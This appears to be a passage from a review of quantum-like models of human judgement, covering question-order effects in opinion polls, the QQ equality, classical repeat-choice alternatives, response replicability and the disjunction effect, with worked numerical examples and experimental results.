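Passing also means little when question order has no effect, because two identical tables satisfy the equality automatically, or when the answers barely vary. Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, put 18 pairs of questions, including the Clinton and Gore pair, to a small language model. Its answers were nearly deterministic for 17 of the pairs, and swapping the labels of the two options changed whether some pairs passed. The results therefore don't show how the model arrived at its answers.

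### The polls and the 70 surveys

Researchers test the equality on a survey by comparing, between the two question orders, the share of respondents who said yes to one question and no to the other. The z-score is the difference between the two shares divided by its standard error, and the difference is significant at the 5% level if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. Wang and Busemeyer applied this test to Moore's four polls and to two laboratory experiments of their own, one on racial hostility and one on affirmative action for racial minorities and for women.

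| Questions A and B | Different answers, A first | Different answers, B first | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton, Gore | 22.1% | 22.5% | −0.11 |
| Gingrich, Dole | 40.3% | 40.6% | −0.09 |
| Racial hostility (Gallup) | 17.9% | 19.8% | −0.74 |
| Rose, Jackson | 34.2% | 19.0% | 5.30 |
| Racial hostility (laboratory) | 35.3% | 27.8% | 1.22 |
| Affirmative action (laboratory) | 20.3% | 16.0% | 0.83 |

Five of the six pass. The laboratory experiments add little because they had only 106 to 118 people in each order, so the shares would have had to differ by about 12 points to reach significance. Even the Clinton and Gore poll has an 80% chance of detecting a violation only if the violation is about 8 points or more.

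The baseball poll badly violates the QQ equality. Wang and Busemeyer argue that this is expected, because Gallup explained before each question why the player was ineligible. The proof assumes that only answering the first question changes a person's state before the second, and here respondents also received new information. Excluding the poll is fair, since the assumption is part of the proof. But it was the only one of the six data sets with a subtractive effect, so the equality was not confirmed for that type.

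Wang, Solloway and colleagues (2014), in *Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments*, then tested the equality on the two laboratory experiments and 70 national surveys, each with 651 to 3,006 participants. According to Inside Science, four of the surveys were Gallup polls and 66 came from the Pew Research Center between 2001 and 2011. The investigators' grant report on Grantome describes the order effects in these surveys as large and significant, so a lack of order effects does not explain why the equality held.

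Busemeyer and Wang (2015) plot each survey as a point, with the change between question orders in the share answering "yes to A, no to B" on one axis and the change in the share answering "no to A, yes to B" on the other. In the Clinton and Gore poll, these changes are +1.9 and −2.2 percentage points. If the QQ equality holds, the two changes cancel, so every point falls on a line through zero with a slope of −1. The 70 points lie close to that line, and the correlation between the two changes is −0.82.

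Sampling error alone could not produce this correlation. Two shares of one group are negatively correlated because a person counted in one cannot be counted in the other, but for shares like those in the Clinton and Gore poll the correlation would be only about −0.1. In many of the surveys, then, question order changed both mixed shares, and the two changes largely offset each other.

Inside Science also reports that the equality did not hold when a third question came between the two. The projective model allows for this, since answering the third question would move the arrow again. The finding agrees with the explanation of the baseball poll, although an ordinary account of context would also predict that intervening questions matter.

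### Bayesian and anchoring models

Bayesian models follow classical probability, so question order has no effect in them unless the modeller labels each answer with the order in which the questions were asked. Wang and Busemeyer accept that modellers can do this, but object that the labels only describe the findings after the fact and do not constrain them.

In *Incorporating episodic memory into quantum models of judgment and decision*, Busemeyer, Ozawa and colleagues (2025) give a more psychological reason. They imagine an investor, Anita, whose client asks her to predict whether the government will pass a tax bill. Predicting tells her nothing new about the bill, so she has no reason to change her beliefs under Bayesian theory, but in a quantum-like model the prediction itself changes her state.

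A Bayesian can reply that being asked a question is sometimes informative, because it can bring to mind facts that the person would otherwise not have used. A question about Clinton might remind people of scandals in his administration and make them think less well of Gore. In Bayesian terms, the reminder multiplies the odds of a yes by some factor. Gore's odds were 76.2 to 23.8, or about 3.2 to 1, when his question came first and 2 to 1 when it came second, so the factor is 0.63. Clinton's odds rose from 1.15 to 1.43 when his question came second, so his factor is 1.24.

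The two factors reproduce both second-place rates exactly, but they are fitted values, as λ is. Bayes's theorem does not relate 0.63 to 1.24, or either of them to the share of people who answer differently about the two men. A Bayesian model of this kind can satisfy the equality, but only by coincidence unless the modeller adds a reason for the two updates to balance.

Markov models do not guarantee the equality either. They treat the mind as moving between states with certain probabilities, and they can include a memory of the first answer. But the chance of moving from state 1 to state 2 need not match the chance of moving back, and the projective model yields the equality because those two chances do match.

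Psychologists often explain order effects by anchoring and adjustment, in which a person starts from an initial value and adjusts it too little or in a biased way. Busemeyer and Wang report that traditional models of this heuristic fail on the 70 surveys. Kang, citing the 2014 study's supporting material, adds that such a model can satisfy the equality only if the bias is equally strong in both orders. In the same material's simulations of people partly revising their answers, the two shares differed by less than 1.5 points, a gap too small to distinguish from zero even in a survey of 3,006 people.

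### Repeating the first answer

Wang and colleagues challenged others to find a classical model that yields the equality. Kellen, Singmann and Batchelder (2018) answered with a class of "repeat-choice" models in *Classic-Probability Accounts Of Mirrored (Quantum-Like) Order Effects In Human Judgments*. Some predict the equality without any adjustable parameter, and others make it very likely in advance. Overall, they fit the survey data about as well as the quantum model does. Another classical model, in which people reason correctly but with random error, can explain the equality if the first question primes the second.

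Kang proves this for a simple mechanism called symmetric repetition. A person answers the first question as she would if it were asked alone. On the second question, she repeats her first answer with probability r, and otherwise answers as if she had been asked only that question. The probability r is the same for both question orders and both answers.

Suppose 60% of people say yes to A when it comes first, 40% say yes to B when it comes first, and r is 0.5. Of 100 people asked A first, 60 say yes. Half of them repeat their yes on B, and 40% of the other 30 also say yes to B, so 30 + 12 = 42 say yes to both. The other 18 say no to B. Of the 40 who said no to A, half repeat their no, and 40% of the other 20, or 8 people, say yes to B. The same calculation with B first gives the other column.

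| | A first | B first |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 42 | 32 |
| Yes to A only | 18 | 18 |
| Yes to B only | 8 | 8 |
| No to both | 32 | 42 |
| All who say yes to A | 60 | 50 |
| All who say yes to B | 50 | 40 |

Each question's rate moves by 10 points when it comes second, and the share with different answers is 26% in both orders. To see why, write p(A) and p(B) for the two rates. People give different answers only if they don't repeat themselves and their separate answers differ, which happens with probability

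(1 − r) × [p(A)(1 − p(B)) + (1 − p(A)) p(B)]

Swapping A and B leaves this unchanged, so the equality holds exactly for every value of r and every pair of rates. This result does not depend on interference or collapse.

The symmetry is essential, because Kang shows that if people repeat a yes more readily than a no, the two shares differ by the difference between the repetition rates multiplied by the difference between p(A) and p(B). In the example, p(A) and p(B) differ by 0.2, so repetition rates of 50% after a yes and 30% after a no would produce a gap of 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 percentage points. A gap of that size would usually be too small to detect in a survey of 900 people.

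Copying also describes the Clinton and Gore poll well, once we allow that opinions of the two men go together. Suppose that 47% of people would privately say yes to both, 5% to Clinton only, 28% to Gore only and 20% to neither, and that one person in three repeats the first answer whatever the second question is. With unrounded figures, this model gives:

| | Clinton first: poll | Clinton first: model | Gore first: poll | Gore first: model |
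|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 49.0% | 48.8% | 56.3% | 56.4% |
| Yes to Clinton only | 4.5% | 3.5% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Yes to Gore only | 17.7% | 18.8% | 19.9% | 18.8% |
| No to both | 28.9% | 28.9% | 21.3% | 21.3% |

The remaining differences are well within sampling error (p = 0.23). The model has four adjustable parameters for six independent numbers, so a good fit was not guaranteed.

### Does repetition fit the other surveys?

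Wang and colleagues had already considered and rejected a repeat-choice model. In the invented example, each rate moves halfway towards the other because r is 0.5. Simple repetition should therefore produce large order effects for questions with very different first-place rates and small ones for questions with similar rates. Kang reports that the correlation between the predicted and observed patterns was only 0.04.

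Part of this evidence depends on treating all respondents as alike, and Kellen and colleagues argue that doing so leads researchers to wrongly reject some classical models at a non-negligible rate. In an invented example, half of the population says yes to A 30% of the time and to B 70% of the time, and never repeats an answer. The other half says yes to A 70% of the time and to B 30% of the time, but half the time it repeats its first answer on the second question. Overall, each question gets 50% yes when asked first, so a repetition model that treats everyone alike predicts no order effect. But the second group says yes 50% of the time to whichever question comes second. Asking B second therefore raises its overall yes rate from 50% to 60%, and asking A second lowers its rate from 50% to 40%.

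The equality still holds after this mixing, as long as random assignment puts the same mix of people in each order. If the share of people who give different answers to the two questions is the same in both orders within each half, it is also the same in both orders for the whole population. Differences between people can therefore explain why order effects don't track the overall rates even though the equality holds.

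But they can't make symmetric repetition fit every survey. Copying moves people between "yes to both" and "no to both" and leaves each of the mixed rows the same in both orders, as in the invented table, whatever the mixture of people who copy. If moving one question from first to second raises its yes rate, the same move must lower the other's by the same amount. In the Gallup poll on racial hostility, both rates rose. When the question about white people came first, 8 of 459 respondents (1.7%) said that many white people dislike black people but not the reverse. When it came second, 67 of 486 (13.8%) said so. The opposite combination fell from 16.1% to 6.0%, so the two changes nearly cancelled. The correlation of −0.82 between these changes across the 70 surveys also counts against pure copying, under which both changes would be only sampling error.

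Any repeat-choice model that fits such polls must therefore do more than copy the previous answer. For the racial hostility poll, one simple addition is enough. Suppose that nobody copies, but that one in five of those who would have said "only a few" to the second question says "many" instead, perhaps because the first question has made them think about racial tension. If 39.6% would privately say "many" to both questions, 2.4% only about white people, 6.0% only about black people and 52% to neither, the model gives:

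| | White people first: poll | White people first: model | Black people first: poll | Black people first: model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Many" to both | 39.9% | 40.1% | 40.1% | 40.8% |
| "Many" for white people only | 1.7% | 1.9% | 13.8% | 12.8% |
| "Many" for black people only | 16.1% | 16.4% | 6.0% | 4.8% |
| "Many" to neither | 42.3% | 41.6% | 40.1% | 41.6% |

The differences are again within sampling error (p = 0.33). The model violates the equality by only 0.7 points, far too little for the poll to detect.

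Classical accounts have explained one poll by copying and another by a drift towards "many", and both explanations were chosen after the results were known. The projective model covers both polls with one principle, which is its advantage here. It still needs a separate θ for each pair of questions, and the value of θ, set after the fact, determines which of Moore's four types appears. Wang and Busemeyer suggest a harder test with three questions, A, B and C. In the plane, the values of θ for A with B and for B with C would fix the value for A with C in advance.

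The drift model can also be tested, because it predicts a violation equal to the size of the drift multiplied by the difference between the two questions' first-place rates. With a drift of one in five and rates 20 points apart, the violation would be 4 points, and its sign would depend on which question has the higher first-place rate. That would usually be too small to detect in a single survey, but it should be detectable in 70 surveys together.

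## Questions asked twice and other tests the simplest quantum model fails

The QQ equality holds for projective models of any size, so its success in the surveys doesn't show which of them is right. The simplest model, which gives each answer a single axis, makes sharper predictions than the others. Two of these predictions concern how answers depend on earlier answers. One is the reciprocity rule, and the other is about what happens when someone hears the same question again.

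### One angle for eight rates

Boyer-Kassem and colleagues wrote out the reciprocity rule, p(A|B) = p(B|A), for every pair of answers and called the result the grand reciprocity equations. Two yes/no questions in both orders give eight conditional rates. Four of them are the rates at which people answer the second question the same way as the first, and the model requires these to be equal:

p(B|A) = p(A|B) = p(not B|not A) = p(not A|not B)

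Each of the other four is 1 minus this number, so the angle between the two pairs of axes fixes all eight.

In the poll about Bill Clinton and Al Gore, the four rates that should match are:

| First answer | Same answer to the second question |
|---|---|
| Yes to Clinton | 219 of 239 (92%) |
| No to Clinton | 129 of 208 (62%) |
| Yes to Gore | 243 of 329 (74%) |
| No to Gore | 92 of 103 (89%) |

Of the people who trusted Clinton, 92% also trusted Gore, but only 62% of those who distrusted Clinton also distrusted Gore. The simplest quantum model relates the two questions by a single angle, so it predicts that these percentages are equal.

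Boyer-Kassem and colleagues tested the equations on the 70 national surveys that had supported the QQ equality and on two laboratory experiments. They compared the four rates in pairs, six comparisons per data set, and corrected the p-values for the number of comparisons. A single significant difference is enough to reject the model. Chance alone would produce one in at most about 5% of data sets, or three or four of the 72. The model failed on 65, and the average data set failed 3.6 of the six comparisons.

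The simplest quantum-like model fits only the seven data sets that passed, and these show no significant order effect, so a classical model can explain them just as well.

### Larger answers and what they cost

Busemeyer and Wang (2017) reply in *Is there a problem with quantum models of psychological measurements?* that models with one axis per answer are "toy" models, useful for drawing pictures, and that the models they actually apply give each answer many dimensions. Boyer-Kassem and colleagues agree that their test doesn't apply to these higher-dimensional models.

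The 65 failures rule out a single angle shared by everyone, but the simple model could still hold for each person separately, with angles that differ between people. Boyer-Kassem and colleagues argue that the equations would hold for the whole population even then, since averaging equal rates gives equal rates. That would be right for a plain average over everybody, but a survey measures the rate of yes to B only among people who said yes to A. Suppose that half of the population is certain to say yes to A and has an angle of 0 degrees between the questions, while the other half is certain to say no to A and has an angle of 45 degrees. Then everyone who says yes to A also says yes to B, but only half of those who say no to A also say no to B. The two rates differ, although every individual obeys reciprocity.

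Giving each answer more dimensions is mathematically equivalent to letting the angle between the questions vary from person to person. A theorem of Camille Jordan shows that the subspaces for any two yes/no questions split into separate planes, each with its own angle, plus some axes that the questions share. A person whose answers have many dimensions therefore has the same response probabilities as someone drawn at random from a population with various angles.

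Either change removes most of the model's testable predictions. In the plane, the answers to two questions asked in both orders must satisfy three equations. When answers are represented by larger subspaces, only the QQ equality and some looser limits remain. For example, the model still allows no order effect if nobody ever gives different answers to the two questions.

A model can have more dimensions without having more adjustable parameters. Busemeyer and Wang's model for rating scales has 99 dimensions but only two adjustable parameters for each change of question. Boyer-Kassem and colleagues ask for a reason to add dimensions, and quote Pothos and Busemeyer's own principle that "Dimensionality is not a free parameter". Physicists who assign several dimensions to one measured value usually explain this by a symmetry, and can often separate the dimensions experimentally, for instance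 with a magnetic field.

The psychological counterpart would be a set of more detailed questions. Busemeyer and colleagues give the example of an investor who can feel any of 101 degrees of relaxation and reports being "relaxed" whenever she is above the middle one. That answer covers 50 dimensions, so its probabilities need not satisfy reciprocity. A question about her exact degree of relaxation would have one dimension per answer, so its probabilities should satisfy a version of the equations with 101 options. Boyer-Kassem and colleagues suggest testing larger models this way, though they admit that such detailed questions may be hard to find.

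### Asking the same question again

If a pollster asks someone whether Clinton is honest, then whether Gore is, and then about Clinton again, we would expect both answers about Clinton to match. Khrennikov, Basieva and colleagues (2014), in *Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements*, call this response replicability and prove that a projective model cannot produce both it and order effects. Busemeyer and Dzhafarov, who disagree about whether quantum-like models are needed, are both coauthors of the paper.

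They think it would be bizarre for people to change their answers to many questions, such as whether they like chocolate at all. But they accept that some answers can change. Someone who wants a chocolate bar may no longer want it after a question about losing weight.

The earlier example in the plane, with 30 degrees between the axes for A and those for B, shows the difficulty. Take 400 people who have just said yes to A. Their arrows all lie on A's yes axis, so 75% of them say yes to B and 25% say no. The arrows move again, and then A comes back:

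| Answer to B | People | Yes to A again | Now no to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 300 | 225 | 75 |
| No | 100 | 25 | 75 |
| Total | 400 | 250 | 150 |

The model therefore predicts that 37.5% of these 400 people will reverse an answer they gave a moment ago. It predicts that none would have done so if they had heard A twice in a row.

In general, if the angle is δ, the share who switch is ½ sin²(2δ), whichever answer they gave first. This is zero only at 0 or 90 degrees, where the two questions share their axes. The largest possible gap between the rate of yes to A alone and the rate after B is ½ sin(2δ), which is zero at the same angles. So if nobody switches, the order of asking makes no difference. Khrennikov and colleagues prove the same for any number of dimensions. They also show that using POVMs, a common generalisation of projective measurements, doesn't solve the problem, because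 POVMs must be projective if people are to repeat their answers.

### How much switching does the model need?

The conflict with common sense can also be mild. Since the gap is at most ½ sin(2δ), the share who switch is at least twice the square of the gap, which is small when the gap is small. By Jordan's theorem, this minimum also applies to answers with more dimensions, where different planes have different angles.

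In the poll, Gore's rate was 9.5 percentage points lower when his question came second. In a quantum model, at least 2 × 0.095², or about 1.8%, of people would therefore have to switch their answer when one of the questions was asked again. In a two-dimensional model, about 35% would have to switch, because about 22% of people answered the two questions differently.

The predicted share of people who switch can therefore be anything from one in three to one in fifty, depending on how many dimensions the modeller allows. If the true figure were 1.8%, about six people in a sample of 325 would switch, so an experiment wouldn't need to be large to find them. But about as many might switch because they misread the question or pressed the wrong button.

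### What people do when they hear a question again

In 2014, Khrennikov and colleagues argued for response replicability without testing it, and noted that they knew of no systematic study. *Quantum Cognition Beyond Hilbert Space I* (2016) described the effect as "still waiting for a clear experimental confirmation". Busemeyer and colleagues wrote in 2025 that there is "very scant evidence" even for immediate repetition.

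For some perceptual judgements, people often change their answer when the same question is repeated. The preprint of *Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements* uses an older experiment by Atkinson, Carterette and Kinchla, in which 24 observers judged which of two side-by-side fields of light was brighter. When the fields were identical, observers chose left and right equally often. When identical fields appeared on two trials in a row, observers who had said "left" the first time said it again 53% of the time, and those who had said "right" repeated it 60% of the time. A projective model can allow for this only if the state also changes between trials. Khrennikov and colleagues think opinions differ from these judgements because a person recognises a question she has already answered, whereas one faint light looks like another.

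Busemeyer and Wang ran an experiment to test the 2014 argument. They recruited 325 people through Amazon's crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk and gave them 12 pairs of issues that had shown order effects in earlier research, such as approval of President Obama and satisfaction with the country. Each participant rated issue A on a slider from 0 to 100, then issue B, then A again.

The main difficulty was that people might recall their first answer, whereas the quantum prediction applies only to people who judge the issue afresh. Busemeyer and Wang therefore used a fine-grained scale, which makes an answer harder to remember, and had participants memorise a three-digit number with each of the first two ratings. Before the final rating, the instructions reminded participants that they had just thought about issue B and asked for their view of A "AT THIS MOMENT".

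Many ratings changed. For each participant, Busemeyer and Wang calculated the standard deviation of the change in A across the 12 issues. This standard deviation averaged about 10 points on the 100-point scale, but it was below 3.5 for a quarter of participants and above 15 for another quarter.

They also tested a more specific prediction from their earlier quantum-like model of rating scales, that the less closely ratings of A and B agree, the less closely the two ratings of A should agree. Across the 12 pairs of issues, the two measures of agreement correlated at 0.86. In 10 of the 12 pairs, the second rating of A also correlated more strongly with the rating of B than the first did, as if answering B had moved people's ratings of A towards their ratings of B.

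Ordinary measurement error would explain much of this. People with only a vague opinion on an issue will place the slider differently from one moment to the next, which lowers the correlation between the two ratings of A and between A and anything else, including B. If opinions are vaguer on some issues than on others, the same pattern would appear across the 12 pairs. Psychologists would expect anchoring to produce the pull towards B, and Busemeyer and Wang describe their model as a kind of anchoring and adjustment.

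Asking A twice in a row would have helped to separate these explanations, because the projective model requires the two answers to correlate perfectly, whereas measurement error would make them differ. Busemeyer and Wang left this condition out because it would have changed the time between the two ratings and made recall easier. Both are real problems, but they could have avoided the first by putting a neutral question in the middle, one whose order relative to A makes no difference. The projective model predicts that nobody changes their answer to A after such a question. All 12 of their pairs consisted of issues with known order effects, so the experiment does not show how much ratings change without incompatibility.

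The experiment also measured changes in rating, whereas the 2014 paper discussed changes of answer. A move from 80 to 70 changes the rating but not the answer, since both mean approval. Busemeyer and Wang's model predicts that real reversals are rare, at most about 10% even for the most dissimilar issues. They report how far the slider moved, which doesn't show how often anyone went from yes to no.

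In 2025, Fuyama and colleagues still knew of only this one experiment, and they described a heated debate about how to interpret it. The wording asks people what they think now that they have considered another issue, which invites them to reconsider. Busemeyer and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the result controversial. But without such an invitation, people may answer from memory, and then the experiment does not test how judgements change. The more carefully an experimenter prevents recall, the less the result applies to an ordinary interview, where people can remember their earlier answers.

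### Opinions that change when someone answers

A quantum instrument can specify separately the probability of each answer and the state after it, which a projective model ties together. Basieva and Khrennikov showed that the simplest non-projective instruments still can't combine order effects with response replicability. Ozawa and Khrennikov (2019), in *Application of Theory of Quantum Instruments to Psychology*, combine the two by using more general instruments.

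Their example has four basic states, one for each combination of answers to A and B. When someone answers A, she gives the answer in her state, and her opinion on B then becomes the opposite of that answer. After a yes to A, her state is "yes to A, no to B", and after a no it is "no to A, yes to B". Answering B changes her opinion on A in the same way. If she is asked A again, her state still contains her first answer, so she repeats it.

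Suppose 60% of people say yes to A when it is asked first, and 30% say no to B when it is asked first. If everybody answers the second question differently from the first, 60% say yes to A and no to B when A comes first, but only 30% do when B comes first. In the Clinton and Gore poll, only 22% answered the second question differently from the first. The example proves that the combination is mathematically possible, but no real survey looks like it.

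A later version by the same two authors is more flexible and also satisfies the QQ equality. Busemeyer and colleagues describe it as a population with three types of people:

- Some people give their private answers to both questions, and answering changes nothing.
- Some bring their opinion on the second question into agreement with their first answer.
- Some change their opinion on the second question, if necessary, so that it disagrees with their first answer.

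Everyone gives the same answer when a question is repeated. The QQ equality holds because the people who always match their second answer to their first never give two different answers, those who always give the opposite answer do so in both orders, and the rest have the same private opinions whichever question comes first.

People of the agreeing type behave exactly like those in the classical repeat-choice models of the surveys, who copy their first answer. The model also doesn't need superposition. Each person starts with a definite opinion on both questions, and Busemeyer and colleagues point out that the state never becomes superposed with respect to the basic states. Fuyama and colleagues see this as a gain, since it restores a consistent set of opinions that exist before anyone asks. They consider the model non-classical because its changes of state depend on their order. But classical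 models can have this property too. According to *Quantum-like Cognition in Process Theories*, which Ozawa also co-wrote, even simple deterministic classical models can show all these effects together.

The price of the three types is that they can reproduce any result that satisfies the QQ equality. In the Clinton and Gore poll, one can assume that about 78% of people always agree with their first answer and about 22% always contradict it, and then choose how each type answers the first question:

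| | Clinton first | Gore first |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing type: yes to the first question | 63% | 73% |
| Contradicting type: yes to the first question | 20% | 89% |

This reproduces the poll exactly, except for a 0.3-point difference between the two orders in the share of people who gave different answers to the two questions. The same recipe works for any two tables with equal shares of differing answers, because the agreeing type can produce any split between "yes to both" and "no to both", and the contradicting type can produce any split between the two mixed combinations. For two questions, each asked once, the model therefore rules out only violations of the QQ equality. It fits the poll without the third type of person, whose answers need no explanation, but this requires one American in five to have automatically contradicted whatever they had just said, which is hard to believe.

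### Models with a memory

Busemeyer and colleagues compare this account with two others that keep incompatible questions. In both, a person answers a question for the first time as in a projective model and stores her answer in memory.

In the model that Busemeyer proposed in 2023, people differ in how they answer a repeated question. Judgement-based responders consider it afresh, so their answer can change. Memory-based responders in effect answer a different question, about what they said last time. If the angle is 30 degrees and 80% of people answer from memory, 7.5% of the whole group should switch, compared with 37.5% if everyone considered the question afresh.

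This seems a plausible description of people, and it explains why experimental psychologists put filler questions between repetitions. But the share who answer from memory is estimated from the same data it is meant to explain, and some share will fit any rate of switching between zero and the projective model's prediction. The model becomes testable if the share must change predictably, for example by rising when the delay is short and falling when the intervening task is demanding. The total rate of switching could never exceed 50%, the most the projective model allows.

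In the newest model, from the 2025 paper, everyone follows the same rule. For each question, a person's memory holds "yes", "no" or "not yet answered". If it holds yes or no, she repeats that answer; otherwise she answers from her current beliefs. Her beliefs can change while the remembered answer stays the same, so she may remember agreeing with a statement she now doubts. The three-type model treats memory and belief as the same thing.

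In Busemeyer and colleagues' version, this model has a two-dimensional belief space, with one pair of axes for each question. Its memory has no effect until a question is repeated, so the first answers to A and B must obey the grand reciprocity equations, which 65 of the 72 data sets violate. Fitting those surveys would require more dimensions, and the objections to unexplained dimensions would apply again.

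### What each model still rules out

The models differ mainly in what they allow when A comes back after B:

| Model | A, then B, then A | Different answers to A and B |
|---|---|---|
| One axis per answer | Some switch if order matters | Equally often in both orders |
| Projective, larger answers | Some switch if order matters, perhaps very few | Equally often in both orders |
| Three types of people | Nobody switches | Equally often in both orders |
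| Judgement or memory | Any rate up to the projective one | Equally often in both orders |
| Recorded answers | Nobody switches | Equally often in both orders |
| Instruments in general | Depends on the instrument | Any pattern |

All the models in the first five rows require a person to give the same answer when asked the same question twice in a row. A large experiment on immediate repetition could therefore count against all of them, and would also show how often people change an answer by mistake. Without that error rate, nobody can tell whether a few reversals after an intervening question support the projective model or refute the models that forbid switching.

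The simplest model also predicts that people who first said yes and people who first said no should switch answers at the same rate. Yes/no data from an experiment like Busemeyer and Wang's would be enough to test this. There is no reason to expect an ordinary reminder to work equally in both directions. A question about scandals, for instance, would probably turn more people against a politician than in his favour.

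Instruments in general are much harder to refute. Fuyama and colleagues recommend instruments that give definite answers, and the same answer when a question is immediately repeated, but do not follow the projection rule. They count it as an advantage that these instruments can violate the QQ equality, because data on how readers interpret a short story violate it, and no projective model can fit such data. But since these instruments can either satisfy or violate the equality, it can't be used to test them. The 70 surveys therefore don't support instruments in general, unless proponents of these models give a reason, independent of the answers, why opinion polls should satisfy the equality and interpretations of stories should not.

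## Choices with known and unknown outcomes

Some experiments replace the first question with an event, such as a coin toss. The experimenter tells people the outcome or withholds it, then offers them a choice. In some of these experiments, people choose an option less often when they don't know the outcome than when they know it, whichever outcome it is. Psychologists call this the disjunction effect. Many authors interpret it as a violation of the sum rule and cite it as one of the main reasons for quantum-like models of choice.

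### The gamble and the sure-thing principle

Tversky and Shafir (1992), in *The Disjunction Effect in Choice Under Uncertainty*, asked 98 people to imagine that they had just played a game with an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, and then offered them the same game again. People first heard that they had won, then a week later that they had lost, and after another ten days that they would learn the result only after deciding. After a win, 69% chose to play again, as did 59% after a loss, but only 36% did when they didn't know the result. Three separate groups of 71 people gave almost the same rates (69%, 57% and 38%). Chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one between 57% and 38% only about 2 times in 100.

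If the law of total probability applied to the three rates, the rate for an unknown result would be 0.5 × 0.69 + 0.5 × 0.59 = 0.64, because the first game was a fair toss. Even with an unfair coin, it could not fall below 0.59. The observed rate was 0.28 below 0.64, which gives an interference coefficient λ of about −0.44.

Tversky and Shafir studied the sure-thing principle, which Leonard Savage stated in 1954. Under this principle, if someone prefers an option when she knows an event happened, and also when she knows it did not, she should prefer it when she doesn't know. In the standard theory of rational choice, this follows because the advantage of accepting a gamble under uncertainty is the weighted average of its advantages given each outcome, and the average of two positive numbers is positive.

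The sure-thing principle concerns one person's preferences, so testing it requires all three answers from the same person. Of the 98 people, 40 accepted the second game both after a win and after a loss, and 26 of those 40 refused it when they didn't know the result. Four others refused it both after a win and after a loss but accepted it when they didn't know the result.

Tversky and Shafir explain this by people's reasons for gambling again. A winner can gamble with money she has just won, and a loser wants to make up the loss. Someone who doesn't know the result has neither reason, and people are reluctant to think through both possibilities. People followed the principle when Tversky and Shafir made them aware of what they would choose in each case. In a test with 87 people who saw all three versions on one page, the rate for the unknown result was higher than the other two.

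They also showed how prospect theory, an account of how people value gains and losses, can produce the effect. The key assumption is that people who don't know the result of the first game leave it out of their calculation. For example, suppose that a gain is worth the square root of its dollar amount, and a loss hurts twice as much as an equal gain pleases. Someone who won the first game and accepts the second ends up with $400 or $100, worth 20 or 10, for an average of 15. The other cases work the same way:

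| First game | Value of refusing | Value of accepting |
|---|---|---|
| Won $200 | 14.1 | 15.0 |
| Lost $100 | −20.0 | −9.1 |
| Unknown, so ignored | 0 | −2.9 |

This person accepts a second gamble after winning the first and after losing it, but refuses when she doesn't know the first outcome. Her choices violate the sure-thing principle, but every probability in the calculation is classical.

### The prisoner's dilemma

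*Modeling the Disjunction Effect within Classical Probability* describes a second experiment by the same two psychologists, which uses the prisoner's dilemma. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other player does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Participants played a series of single games, each supposedly against a different student. They defected in 97% of games when told that the opponent had defected and in 84% when told that the opponent had cooperated. When told nothing about the opponent's move, they defected in only 63%, which is 21 points below the lower of the other two rates.

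### An unresolved belief

In the quantum-like account, a player who knows the opponent's move holds a single belief, while one who doesn't know is in a superposition of "the opponent defects" and "the opponent cooperates". The amplitudes for defecting through each belief can then partly cancel, as the amplitudes for the two slits do.

In Pothos and Busemeyer's 2009 model, this cancellation requires both superposition and a link through which beliefs and actions influence each other, which they call entanglement. The model has four basic states, one for each combination of a belief and an action. If the belief stayed fixed while the player weighed the actions, the final state would still contain a record of which belief led to the choice. Like a detector at the slits, this record would make the probabilities add classically. Pothos and Busemeyer justify the link by research on cognitive dissonance,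 the discomfort people feel when their beliefs and actions clash, and on social projection, the tendency to expect others to act as we do.

Wang and Busemeyer (2016), in *Interference effects of categorization on decision making*, use the same model and state that there is no interference when the strength of this link is zero. The interference therefore comes from an assumed psychological process, and they estimate the strength of that process from the same data they are trying to explain.

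### Judging a face before acting on it

Researchers have also applied this model to experiments in which people judge a face and then decide how to respond to it. Townsend and colleagues began these experiments in 2000 and proposed a classical Markov model for them. They showed people 34 faces, some narrow and some wide. A narrow face belonged to a "bad guy" 60% of the time and a wide face to a "good guy" 60% of the time. Participants could attack or withdraw. Attacking a bad guy was rewarded 70% of the time, as was withdrawing from a good guy. On some trials participants first said whether the face belonged to a good guy or a bad guy, and on others they only chose an action.

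Each participant did both kinds of trial many times, so the experimenters could test the sum rule on individuals. Of the 138 participants, 25% attacked at significantly different rates on the two kinds of trial, compared with about 5% expected by chance.

In 2009, Busemeyer, Wang and Lambert-Mogiliansky repeated the experiment with 26 people. For faces of the usually good type, people attacked at almost the same rate whether or not they judged the face first. For the usually bad type, they attacked 64% of the faces they had called bad and 43% of those they had called good, or 60% overall. When they didn't judge the face first, they attacked 69%. They were therefore more likely to attack without judging the face than after calling it bad, the reverse of the usual disjunction effect.

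Wang and Busemeyer then ran three larger experiments with 721 students in total. The third varied how often the right action paid off. These are the results for the usually bad faces:

| Experiment | People | Attack after "good" | Attack after "bad" | Attack without judging | Published gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 26 | 43% | 64% | 69% | 0.09 |
| First, 2016 | 169 | 41% | 58% | 59% | 0.04 |
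| Second, 2016 | 286 | 37% | 61% | 60% | 0.04 |
| Third, 60% payoff | 129 | 33% | 66% | 62% | 0.03 |
| Third, 80% payoff | 137 | 26% | 75% | 64% | 0.00 |

The gap is significant in every 2016 group except the last, so judging the face seems to make people slightly less likely to attack it. The more surprising result was that people attacked more often without judging than after saying "bad". That difference shrank to one percentage point in the first large experiment and disappeared in the others, where the rate without judging lay between the two conditional rates.

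An ordinary explanation is that people base their choice on the face when they only have to act, but on their own judgement of it once they have given one. Wang and Busemeyer found signs of this, and point out that the judgement adds no information to what the face provides. If people do choose this way, they should also be less likely to attack the usually good faces when they don't judge them, but the experiments show no such gap. Practice is another possible explanation, because in the 2016 experiments each block without judging came after a block with it. However, Wang and Busemeyer saw little sign of learning.

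In the second and third experiments, the computer sometimes told people the category instead of asking for it. This produced positive gaps for the usually bad faces and negative gaps for the usually good ones. A classical Markov model predicts those gaps, because the computer called the usually bad faces "bad" 60% of the time, while people did so about 76% of the time. The same model can't produce a gap when people judge the face themselves if its settings are the same on both kinds of trial.

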